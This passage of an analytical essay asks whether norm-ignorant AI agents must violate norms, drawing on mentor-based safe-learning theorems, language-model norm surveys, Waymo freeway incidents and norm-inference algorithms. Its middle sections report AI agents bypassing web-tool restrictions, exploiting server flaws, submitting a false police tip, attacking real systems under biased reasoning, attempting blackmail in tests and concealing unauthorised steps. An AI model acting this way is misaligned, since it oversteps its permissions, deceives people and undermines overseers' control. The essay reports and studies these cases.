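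This method can also identify things the robot should do. In one test, a toy train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, and the robot's instructions mention only the purple door. A robot penalised using relative reachability lets the train stop, because that measure counts using up a battery as a side effect. A robot using Shah and colleagues' method sees that one battery is missing and the train is still running, infers that Alice wants the train to run, and delivers the next battery.

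The method fails when people's behaviour has left no evidence of what they want. In another test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival did not show that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people want in the atmosphere although they did not put it there.

Many norms leave no visible evidence. If staff tidy the lounge every evening but the cards stay on the table for days, a robot could infer that people want them left alone. But an empty armchair looks the same whether or not it belongs to one resident by custom, and a road shows no sign that drivers waited there for last week's funeral. The algorithm also needs a description of the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and a model of how the room changes over time. The researchers supplied both by hand.

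Even when the method works, the robot infers what Alice wants, which may differ from what her community demands. If she plays loud music every night, the robot may learn from the state of her flat how much she likes it, but not that the neighbours object.

### A mentor who answers questions

A robot that can ask a person does not have to rely on such traces. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when asking is enough to prevent catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent observes its situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. The mentor responds to each situation in a fixed way and, when asked, shows the agent what to do in the current one.

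Each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. If we replace "catastrophe" with "violation", each payoff is one minus the violation hazard.

The agent never observes the payoffs, just as a surgeon can see whether a patient survived but not how likely the patient was to die. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor has a 95 per cent chance and the agent has 90 per cent, the regret is 0.05.

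To reuse a mentor's answer, the agent has to apply it to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as good as doing what the mentor would do now. Specifically, they assume that the loss in payoff is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

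Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero as its run gets longer. This means that in some settings the mentor would certainly avoid catastrophe, but the agent would almost certainly cause one.

The proof uses many small risks. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has determined which of two actions is safe, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The agent meets a million random situations but asks only 1,000 questions.

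1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess on about 90 per cent of its steps.
2. About half of its guesses are wrong, which gives some 450,000 mistakes.
3. Local generalization limits the harm from each mistake. If L is 1, a mistake has on average a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.
4. Together, these mistakes leave the agent with only about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

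The theorem shows that, in the worst case, local generalization alone cannot guarantee safety unless the agent keeps asking. It does not show that every agent that rarely asks will cause a catastrophe, and in a town with simple, uniform customs a few questions might be enough.

### When the agent can ask less often

The second theorem also assumes that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent could learn. The agent must know a class of policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough for ordinary learning algorithms to handle.

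One measure of simplicity is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. For a choice between two actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of answers. For example, suppose the class consists of the policies "stop if at least k people are walking in the road", one for each k. Some of these stop for five people and others do not, but none stops for three people and drives on for ten, so the VC dimension is 1. In the example with 10,000 independent sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and the proof allows it to grow with the length of the run.

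The theorem applies if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in any small part of the range. If the class meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone dimension, the theorem applies even if an opponent chooses every situation. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with two parts. The first makes mistakes rare by assigning a weight to each candidate policy, occasionally asking the mentor a question at random, and lowering the weights of policies that gave the wrong answer. The second limits the harm from each mistake by asking for help unless the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a similar situation.

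With this algorithm, both the regret and the share of steps spent asking go to zero as the planned length of the run increases. An agent with a longer planned run applies a stricter test of similarity from the start, and it asks more questions in total but on a smaller share of its steps. This does not mean that an agent becomes safer over the course of a particular run.

That share can fall very slowly. If one number is enough to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^(5/6), where T is the number of steps. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, this is about 100,000 questions in a million steps. With ten numbers, the bound grows roughly as T^(41/42), or about 720,000 questions in a million steps. Describing a delivery robot's situation would probably take far more than ten numbers.

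### Choices that cannot be undone

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it leaves out an important kind of failure, in which the agent gets itself into a situation the mentor would never have entered. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the results to settings where actions have permanent effects. It starts the agent and the mentor in the same place, lets each continue separately, and compares their total rewards.

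Without help, an agent in such a setting may face the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which without trying one, and it may never be able to go back.

With a mentor and conditions like those of the earlier theorem, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero. This guarantee is weaker than the one for catastrophes, because total regret can keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than the number of steps. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet found. Under their improved bound, if each situation is described by ten numbers, the share of steps spent asking would fall to 1 per cent only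 in runs of around 10⁴⁴ steps, again ignoring constants.

Other researchers avoid the need for a mentor by giving the agent prior knowledge. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises reward while staying within safety limits. Plaut and colleagues discuss algorithms by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024) that satisfy limits the agent does not know at first. But the agent must start with a policy that stays within those limits by some margin. It must also observe how much each action counts towards the limits, and somebody must reset it periodically.

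These requirements are hard to meet for norms. Even if the care robot stayed on its charging dock, it would violate a norm by failing to help somebody who fell in front of it. To confirm that a more useful policy is safe, somebody would have to know the norms or have seen people follow the policy without drawing complaints. The robot would also have to recognize scoldings as penalties, and nobody could reset its surroundings after a mistake such as disrupting a funeral.

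### Mentee

Mentee, Cohen and colleagues' proposed alternative to agents that must try everything, also asks for help. It assigns probabilities to possible environments and to its mentor's possible policies, and hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, measured by reward.

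Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid in which some squares gave rewards and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. On average, it earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps.

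Mentee can outperform its mentor, which is a disadvantage if its reward leaves out the norms. Suppose the mentor is a courier who waits for funeral processions, and Mentee's reward is the number of deliveries. Mentee may learn from the courier how the streets connect, then work out that driving through a procession is faster than waiting. It would earn at least as much as the courier, as the theorem guarantees, but would violate a norm that the courier kept. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm for avoiding catastrophe has no such incentive, because it tries to match the mentor's actions and never uses a reward for deliveries.

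Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee Mentee's overall safety. Mentee explores safely because of the mentor, but it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has learned.

### From catastrophes to norms

Most norm violations are much less serious than the harms these theorems are about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for the difference. One end is the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The other end is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, as if all their past improvements had disappeared. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly below the first value, whereas a catastrophe takes them much of the way to the second.

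If the care robot clears away the cards, it can apologise and the residents can start another game. If the lounge has 30 norms that the robot does not know, and it learns each one after a single scolding, it will violate norms at most 30 times. The manager may well prefer this to having staff answer thousands of questions. But some violations are harder to repair. If the robot tells one resident another's diagnosis, it cannot take the information back.

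The inevitability claim is about whether any violation happens, even one the robot can repair, so the product of payoffs is the right measure. A manager who cares about the total number of violations needs a sum instead, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove a version of their positive theorem for sums. If each payoff is the chance of getting through a step without a violation, the agent's expected number of violations exceeds the mentor's by an amount that goes to zero as the planned run gets longer.

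The algorithm does not depend on the payoffs, so the same guarantee holds for every norm that satisfies local generalization, and nobody has to tell the robot which norms exist. The robot can also use knowledge that people have trouble putting into words. Staff who could not list the lounge's rules can still show the robot what they would do when they see cards on the table.

But many norms do not easily fit local generalization. Suppose the mentor waits for funeral processions but drives between the cars of wedding processions. If driving through a funeral is certain to violate a norm and waiting is certain not to, the payoffs differ by 1. The assumption then requires the funeral and the wedding to be at least 1/L apart, even though both may look like a row of black cars. Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar problem with X-rays. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots larger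 than 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm should count as dissimilar.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that the agent does not need a full description of what makes situations similar, as long as it can detect unfamiliar ones. Even that is hard with norms. A robot that has seen a hundred weddings will ask for help at its first funeral only if its measure of similarity gives weight to features that distinguish the two, such as the coffin. Silly rules are especially difficult because a detail as small as the colour of a feather can determine whether people accept something or mock it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also show that without local generalization or another assumption in its place, the problem is impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class.

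Agents may also fail to ask when a request is plainly ambiguous. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small AI agents that use software tools, including training on examples of mistakes. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact was meant when a new task left this unclear.

### The mentor's own violations

An agent that matches its mentor also matches the mentor's mistakes. If a nurse has a constant chance of violating a norm at each step, however small, her chance of never violating it falls to zero over an endless run. A guarantee that the robot will match her is then meaningless, because no robot could have a lower chance than zero.

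On the limit reading, asking a fallible mentor prevents a violation from being inevitable only if the mentor's hazards shrink fast enough. On the practical reading, asking may still help a great deal. If an untrained robot would violate a norm every week and the nurse does so once in ten years, the manager has good reason to make the robot ask the nurse. Plaut and colleagues recommend using a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to use the agent at all if no such mentor exists.

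The model also treats the number of questions as the only drawback of asking. But asking may itself violate a norm, for example if a robot wakes a care-home nurse at three in the morning to ask about a teacup, or stops a mourner to ask whether this is a funeral. A robot that does not know these norms cannot safely resolve every difficulty by asking unless somebody has told it whom it may ask and when.

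### Does asking end the agent's ignorance?

A defender of the inevitability claim could argue that these theorems support it, because an agent that asks is acquiring knowledge, so its success does not show that an ignorant agent can avoid violations. If the robot stores the answer "wait" with a description of a coffin and mourners, and uses it at the next funeral, it has something close to a representation of the norm. It may not represent that people would object if it crossed, but it is no longer clearly norm-unaware.

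This argument is weaker for a robot that asks every time and stores nothing. Such a robot could wait at a hundred funerals and still have no representation of the custom, because it follows the mentor's instruction each time without knowing the norm. The negative theorem implies that if the mentor's answers follow no learnable pattern, a robot may have to keep relying on the mentor in this way to stay safe.

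A robot can conform reliably by asking only if somebody already knows the norm, or at least acts in accordance with it. But the robot does not have to violate the norm first, as it would if it learned only from scoldings. At its first funeral, a robot that recognises the situation as unfamiliar can stop at the kerb, ask, and wait. It does not have to know the custom when the company sends it into the town, as long as it finds out what to do before it reaches the coffin.

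## Do today's AI systems know human norms, and does knowing prevent violations?

A delivery robot that stops at the kerb to ask about a coffin may already know a good deal about funerals. The argument in five premises assumes an agent with no representation of the norm it violates. The extreme case is a machine that does not know killing is wrong, or Hadfield's visitor from Venus. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not fit that description. They learn by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text, much of which concerns norms, including advice columns, court reports and novels where a guest behaves badly at dinner. To predict the dinner scene well, a model has to predict what will offend the other guests.

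### What language models know

Researchers used to test this knowledge with datasets such as Social Chemistry, which compare a model's judgments with predefined correct answers. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) treated each model as one more participant in a survey. They paired 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and playing cards, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

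The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the averages, and they were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Participants could answer only in whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the model's estimates too, it still beat 553 of the 555 participants. In August 2025 they repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96 per cent. Developers have since released much more capable models.

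The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to estimate the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who enjoys singing on buses but knows that most people dislike it would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is. Even if that is only partly true, a system ignorant of American manners could not have produced estimates this close.

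The models also made some large errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, whereas people rated it 6.4 on average, perhaps because they were thinking of prayer books. It rated drinking water at a job interview 7.9, while people rated it 5.4. Different models' errors were correlated, so a second model checking the first would often miss its errors.

A model can predict what people disapprove of but misjudge what they will do about it. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compared models with people. Most of the closed models, which the public cannot download, rated the appropriateness of behaviour much as people did, with Claude an exception. But the models predicted more punishment and intervention than people did, and people generally preferred restraint. A care-home assistant with this bias might rebuke a resident for humming at breakfast, and so violate a norm about who may rebuke whom.

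People may also hold machines to different norms. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. People judged eight of the eleven possible divisions less appropriate when a language model made them than when a person did, although they considered the same division most appropriate for both. Most of the text models learn from describes how people should treat one another, so a model could know those norms well and still be slightly wrong about what people will accept from a machine.

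Local norms are a larger gap in these systems' knowledge. The scenarios in Strimling and colleagues' survey included playing cards in a dormitory lounge, but a robot could not learn from any book or website that the game on one particular corner table runs for days. For a robot that runs on a language model, premise 2 is false of most general norms but true of many local ones. Simpler machines, such as a robot that has learned by trial and error from delivery times alone, still know no norms at all.

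### Knowing, noticing and acting

A robot with a language model could clear away the residents' cards because it never learned that an unfinished game stays on the table. It may know this norm but think that somebody has forgotten to put the cards back in their box. Or it may recognise an unfinished game and clear it anyway, because its instructions are to empty every table by six.

A robot that does not know to leave a long-running game on the table is ignorant of a norm. If it mistakes the game for a finished one, it is ignorant of a fact, like Rosen's trespasser in the woods, and teaching it more norms would not help. If it recognises the game and clears it anyway, it is not ignorant at all. The residents find a bare table in all three cases, so to tell which had happened they would need to know what the robot had registered, or what it would have done with better information.

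### Closed lanes and patrol cars

Driverless cars are a useful test because their designers know the traffic rules and build the cars to follow them. On 18 May 2026, seven of Waymo's driverless taxis drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company paused its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 of its cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

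The recall filing said the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. In the first case, the car has not detected that the rule applies. In the second, it may recognise the closure but put another requirement first, for example by entering the zone to keep away from a lorry. Better detection of cones would fix only the first fault.

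Waymo's driverless taxis returned to freeways in July with new software. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while the patrol cleared debris from the road. Several officers had to block the car's path before it stayed back with the other traffic.

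On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the new incidents happened after Waymo took corrective action over the ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides everywhere. The suspension is regimentation, since a car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm.

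Waymo's record on injuries is much better. The company says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

These figures are consistent with the ban because they measure injuries. The cars violated a norm in the construction zone on Route 101, but nobody was hurt, so the incident adds nothing to the injury rate. A machine can be safer than human drivers overall and still be worse at following one kind of rule. We would need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes to tell whether Waymo's cars are worse at following this one.

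Fleet size also matters. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If each trip had a one in a million chance of a particular violation, the company should expect about one such violation every two weeks.

### What Claude did on real websites

Language models now act as agents that browse websites, run programs and fill in forms to complete a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that some Claude models took on the open internet while doing such work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had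 minimal real-world impact.

In some of these cases Claude seems not to have noticed that a rule applied. During one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model had the instruction but misjudged which click it applied to.

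Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the tip form, posing as someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms.

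This is the gap that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe in incomplete contracts. A human assistant with the same instructions would not need to be told separately not to invent evidence in a murder case. A model that predicts social norms as well as the models in the survey would very probably say that this is wrong, so ignorance of the norm is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone. If so, Claude did not recognize that real police officers might read the form. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody acted on it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

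In other cases the obstacle itself was a sign that Claude should stop. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It tried to use a local government's property map, but had limited ability to click through web pages. It then found access tokens in the site's settings file and used them to get the data directly from the server. Whether this violated a norm is debatable, because the data was public and the site sent those tokens to every visitor's browser. The link-shortening cases are clearer, because Anthropic had put limits on the web tool to block unwanted actions.

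Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the cases it found as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found that model circumventing restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. Such cases could still add up, because an agent that works for hours may produce hundreds of responses on a single task.

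Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and that its new tools for detecting and blocking such actions caught every reported case in tests. These measures would work just as well on a model that knew no norms. Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. Such rewards may teach a model to bypass limits regardless of what it would say about doing so. The company is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use, but says that this may not be enough without other safeguards.

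### How a task can distort what an agent notices

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 examines four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that asked a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. Anthropic at first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was part of a simulation. On that account, they had failed to notice that the norm against breaking into other people's computers applied.

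Further experiments made this explanation less convincing for Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently while it had a task to finish.

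The researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident after editing what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model had overlooked the question of authorisation, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These clues helped Opus 4.7 more than stronger hints that the situation was real helped Mythos 5.

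Anthropic calls the two problems biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. The clearest example of a model acting against a norm it knew is a milder one. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but it took part in it in a simulated business and found reasons to justify doing so.

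An agent's goal can therefore also affect what it notices. If the robot that has to clear every table by six reasons like Mythos 5, it will be more inclined to decide that the card game is over. Telling it the norm would not correct that judgment, but a "still playing" note on the table might.

When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. The incidents were very rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but most of those transcripts did not come from tests in which a model was supposed to attack something.

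Earlier experiments also found a large difference between knowing norms and following them. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a study in which 16 models from several developers worked as agents in fictional companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few alternatives, so this does not show how it would behave in ordinary use. By May 2026, several later Claude models scored zero on the same test, though Anthropic cautioned that they might have already known about it. In newer simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised steps in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario and concealed some of them.

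Anthropic traces the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this is right, the models learned from their training text that people condemn such behaviour, and also that machines can be expected to behave that way.

### When norms conflict

Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that these failures are unsurprising because current training does not give models a way to reason about norms. Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In the most common method, people compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Millière accepts that this training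 makes models behave much better in ordinary use.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Suppose a man asks a care home's chatbot for his aunt's diagnosis, saying he needs it to look after her at the weekend. Answering would help him but might violate her privacy. A good receptionist would first ask who he is and whether his aunt has agreed. Millière thinks people generally resist manipulation better than language models because they can deliberate in this way about which norm matters more in the circumstances. Training on preferences rewards acceptable responses to particular prompts, and in his view produces only "shallow behavioral dispositions". A cleverly worded request can then make the disposition to help override the disposition to avoid harm.

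On this account the chatbot knows both norms but decides wrongly between them, as a Waymo car does if it enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard. Millière also argues that models trained to reason step by step have not solved the problem and may have new weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5 is a supporting example, since it reasoned at length about whether it was in a simulation and this reasoning helped it to continue.

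One reply is that training does more than attach responses to familiar prompts. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training, and that its newest models had the lowest rates. Training that taught only responses to specific prompts should not have helped with new ones. Millière could answer that a lower average rate does not protect against someone who searches for wording that still gets past the training. But this concerns deliberate misuse, and no manipulative user was involved in the false police tip or the closed lanes on Route 101.

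An AI system may also be able to conform to norms without genuine deliberation. If a shallow disposition led the chatbot to refuse every relative who could not prove the aunt's consent, her diagnosis would stay private even though the chatbot had not deliberated. Millière's argument gives a reason to expect such dispositions to fail in unusual cases. How much this matters depends on how often those cases arise and how many people try to create them.

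### How much difference knowledge makes

The inevitability claim is that ignorance of norms leads to violating them. An agent that violates norms it knows does not disprove this, just as a sober driver's crash does not show that drunk driving is safe. But people often also conclude that a machine would stop violating norms if it learned them. The evidence from Claude counts strongly against that conclusion, because a system can know a norm and still violate it.

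Knowledge can still make a large difference, depending on how much the agent already knows. Suppose a robot notices 95 per cent of the cases where a norm it knows applies, and acts on 98 per cent of those it notices. Suppose also that it violates the norm whenever it does not know, notice or act, which is pessimistic, since an ignorant agent may conform by luck. It would then violate norms it knows in about 7 per cent of the cases where they apply, and norms it does not know in every case.

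| Share of the relevant norms the robot knows | Chance of a violation in each situation |
|---|---|
| 99% (general norms, such as not insulting people) | 7.8% |
| 10% (the lounge's own norms) | 90.7% |
| 100% | 6.9% |

Teaching this robot the last few general norms would barely improve its behaviour. Even if it knew every norm, it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of getting through 100 independent situations without a violation, so its designers would do better to work on what it notices and how it acts. In the lounge, however, teaching it the residents' own norms would prevent more than nine in ten of its violations.

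## How do agents learn unfamiliar norms, and how well?

If the staff cannot list the lounge's norms for a care robot, the robot has to work out many of them itself. It could learn from stories, from what people do and avoid doing, or from how people react when somebody breaks a rule. Researchers have developed methods for learning from each of these.

### Learning from stories

One early method used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about everyday situations in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns, and labelled Gallant's actions acceptable and Goofus's unacceptable. They trained BERT, an early language model, on half of the sentences. It classified 90.8 per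 cent of the other half correctly, while people who tried the same task matched the strip's labels 81.8 per cent of the time.

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to guide agents in text-based games. In one game, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the shortest solution is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. An agent rewarded only for finishing is likely to learn that solution. The researchers kept the task reward but had the classifier re-rank the agent's possible actions at every step, which steered the agent towards doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. Agents trained this way behaved more acceptably than agents trained on the task alone.

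An agent can learn norms from stories before deployment, so it does not have to break a norm to learn it. But stories mostly convey widely shared norms, and these stories conveyed American ones. They do not cover a local norm such as leaving the card game on the corner table undisturbed. If the classifier read "he tidied the cards away before tea", it would probably attribute the act to Gallant, the well-behaved character.

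### Inferring rules from what people avoid

Behaviour in the lounge is better evidence of the lounge's norms. Suppose people walking from the door to the kitchen hatch could take a short cut between the corner table and the window, but they all go the long way round. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method for inferring a constraint from behaviour like this. The method assumes the learner already knows what people want, such as reaching the hatch quickly, and searches for restrictions that would explain why they don't take the short cut. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what people want from what they do.

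The method chooses the set of constraints C that makes the observed behaviour D most likely:

C* = the C that maximises P(D | C)

In the simplest version of the model, a permitted route's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward, and a forbidden route's is zero. Suppose the short cut saves enough time to be four times as likely as the long way round if both are permitted. The chance of three people in a row all going round is then 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If a constraint rules out the short cut, the chance is 100 per cent, so the method infers the constraint. According to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the search starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds whichever one most raises the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

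This procedure needs a stopping rule, because forbidding something that nobody did never makes the observations less likely. Without one, the learner would keep adding constraints and eventually forbid everything the residents happened not to do. The model also does not allow for exceptions. If a single visitor takes the short cut, a strict ban has a likelihood of zero, however many others went round.

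The method also does not distinguish norms from other obstacles. Scobee and Sastry tested it partly on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. A path that people avoid because of a sofa can look just like one they avoid out of respect for a card game. The robot would conform either way, but it would draw the wrong conclusion if somebody moved the sofa.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers versions for unpredictable environments, limited demonstrations and groups of agents. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes other versions that estimate how probable different constraints are instead of choosing a single best answer.

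### Bayesian rule induction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, apply similar reasoning directly to norms. Their learner assumes that the agents around it share a set of norms and mostly keep them while pursuing their own interests. It starts with a list of possible norms, gives each a low probability, and updates that probability whenever it sees somebody act:

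P(norm | action) = P(action | norm) × P(norm) / P(action)

Here P(norm) is the learner's earlier estimate of the chance that the norm exists, and P(action | norm) is the chance that somebody would act this way if it did. To calculate the second, the learner works out how good each available action would be for someone who wanted to avoid violating the norm, then assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better actions. P(action) is the overall chance of the action, whether or not the norm exists.

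In the lounge, the candidate norm might be "do not walk between the corner table and the window". Suppose the robot initially gives it a probability of 5 per cent. People would go the long way round 20 per cent of the time without the norm and 95 per cent of the time with it.

| What the robot has seen | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One person goes the long way round | 20% |
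| A second does the same | 54% |
| A third | 85% |
| A fourth | 96% |
| A fifth person takes the short cut | 63% |

If the robot follows every norm that it considers at least 95 per cent likely, it will start going round after the fourth person, without having violated the norm or seen anyone else violate it. The fifth person's short cut makes the robot less confident in the norm but does not rule it out, because the model allows for occasional violations.

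The evidence is strong because going round takes longer. If both routes were equally quick, people with no norm to follow would still go round about half the time, and the robot would need ten observations to become 95 per cent sure. A norm takes longer to learn from behaviour if people would mostly act that way without it, although an agent with similar goals is also less likely to break it.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world of orchards and a river that slowly became polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms, such as one requiring cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent polluted. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 steps. In earlier work, agents that learned by trial and error from punishments needed millions of steps.

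The newcomer also learned norms that did not exist. On average, it became at least 95 per cent sure of 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it was sure of were real. With five real norms, this means it learned roughly four of them and about nine imaginary ones. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, when in fact regular cleaning had kept the river from ever becoming that polluted. Some of the other mistakes came from updating each norm separately. If people stay out of the gap by the window, "keep out of the gap" and "keep two metres from the table" may both become more probable, even though either one alone would explain the behaviour.

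A care robot that inferred prohibitions that don't exist would be less useful, but it could still obey the real ones. Missing a duty is more serious. The newcomer had an average confidence of only 40 per cent in one of the five norms, which required farmers to pay cleaners with apples. Farmers often had to chase a cleaner to hand over the apples, and when they failed, the newcomer tended to take this as a sign that the duty did not exist. A care robot could make the same mistake if staff were supposed to answer every call bell within a minute but were usually too busy.

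Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated the 68 candidate norms from a fixed vocabulary of objects and thresholds, and the learner could not discover a norm outside that list. They suggest that language models could supply candidates in future.

### Learning from sanctions

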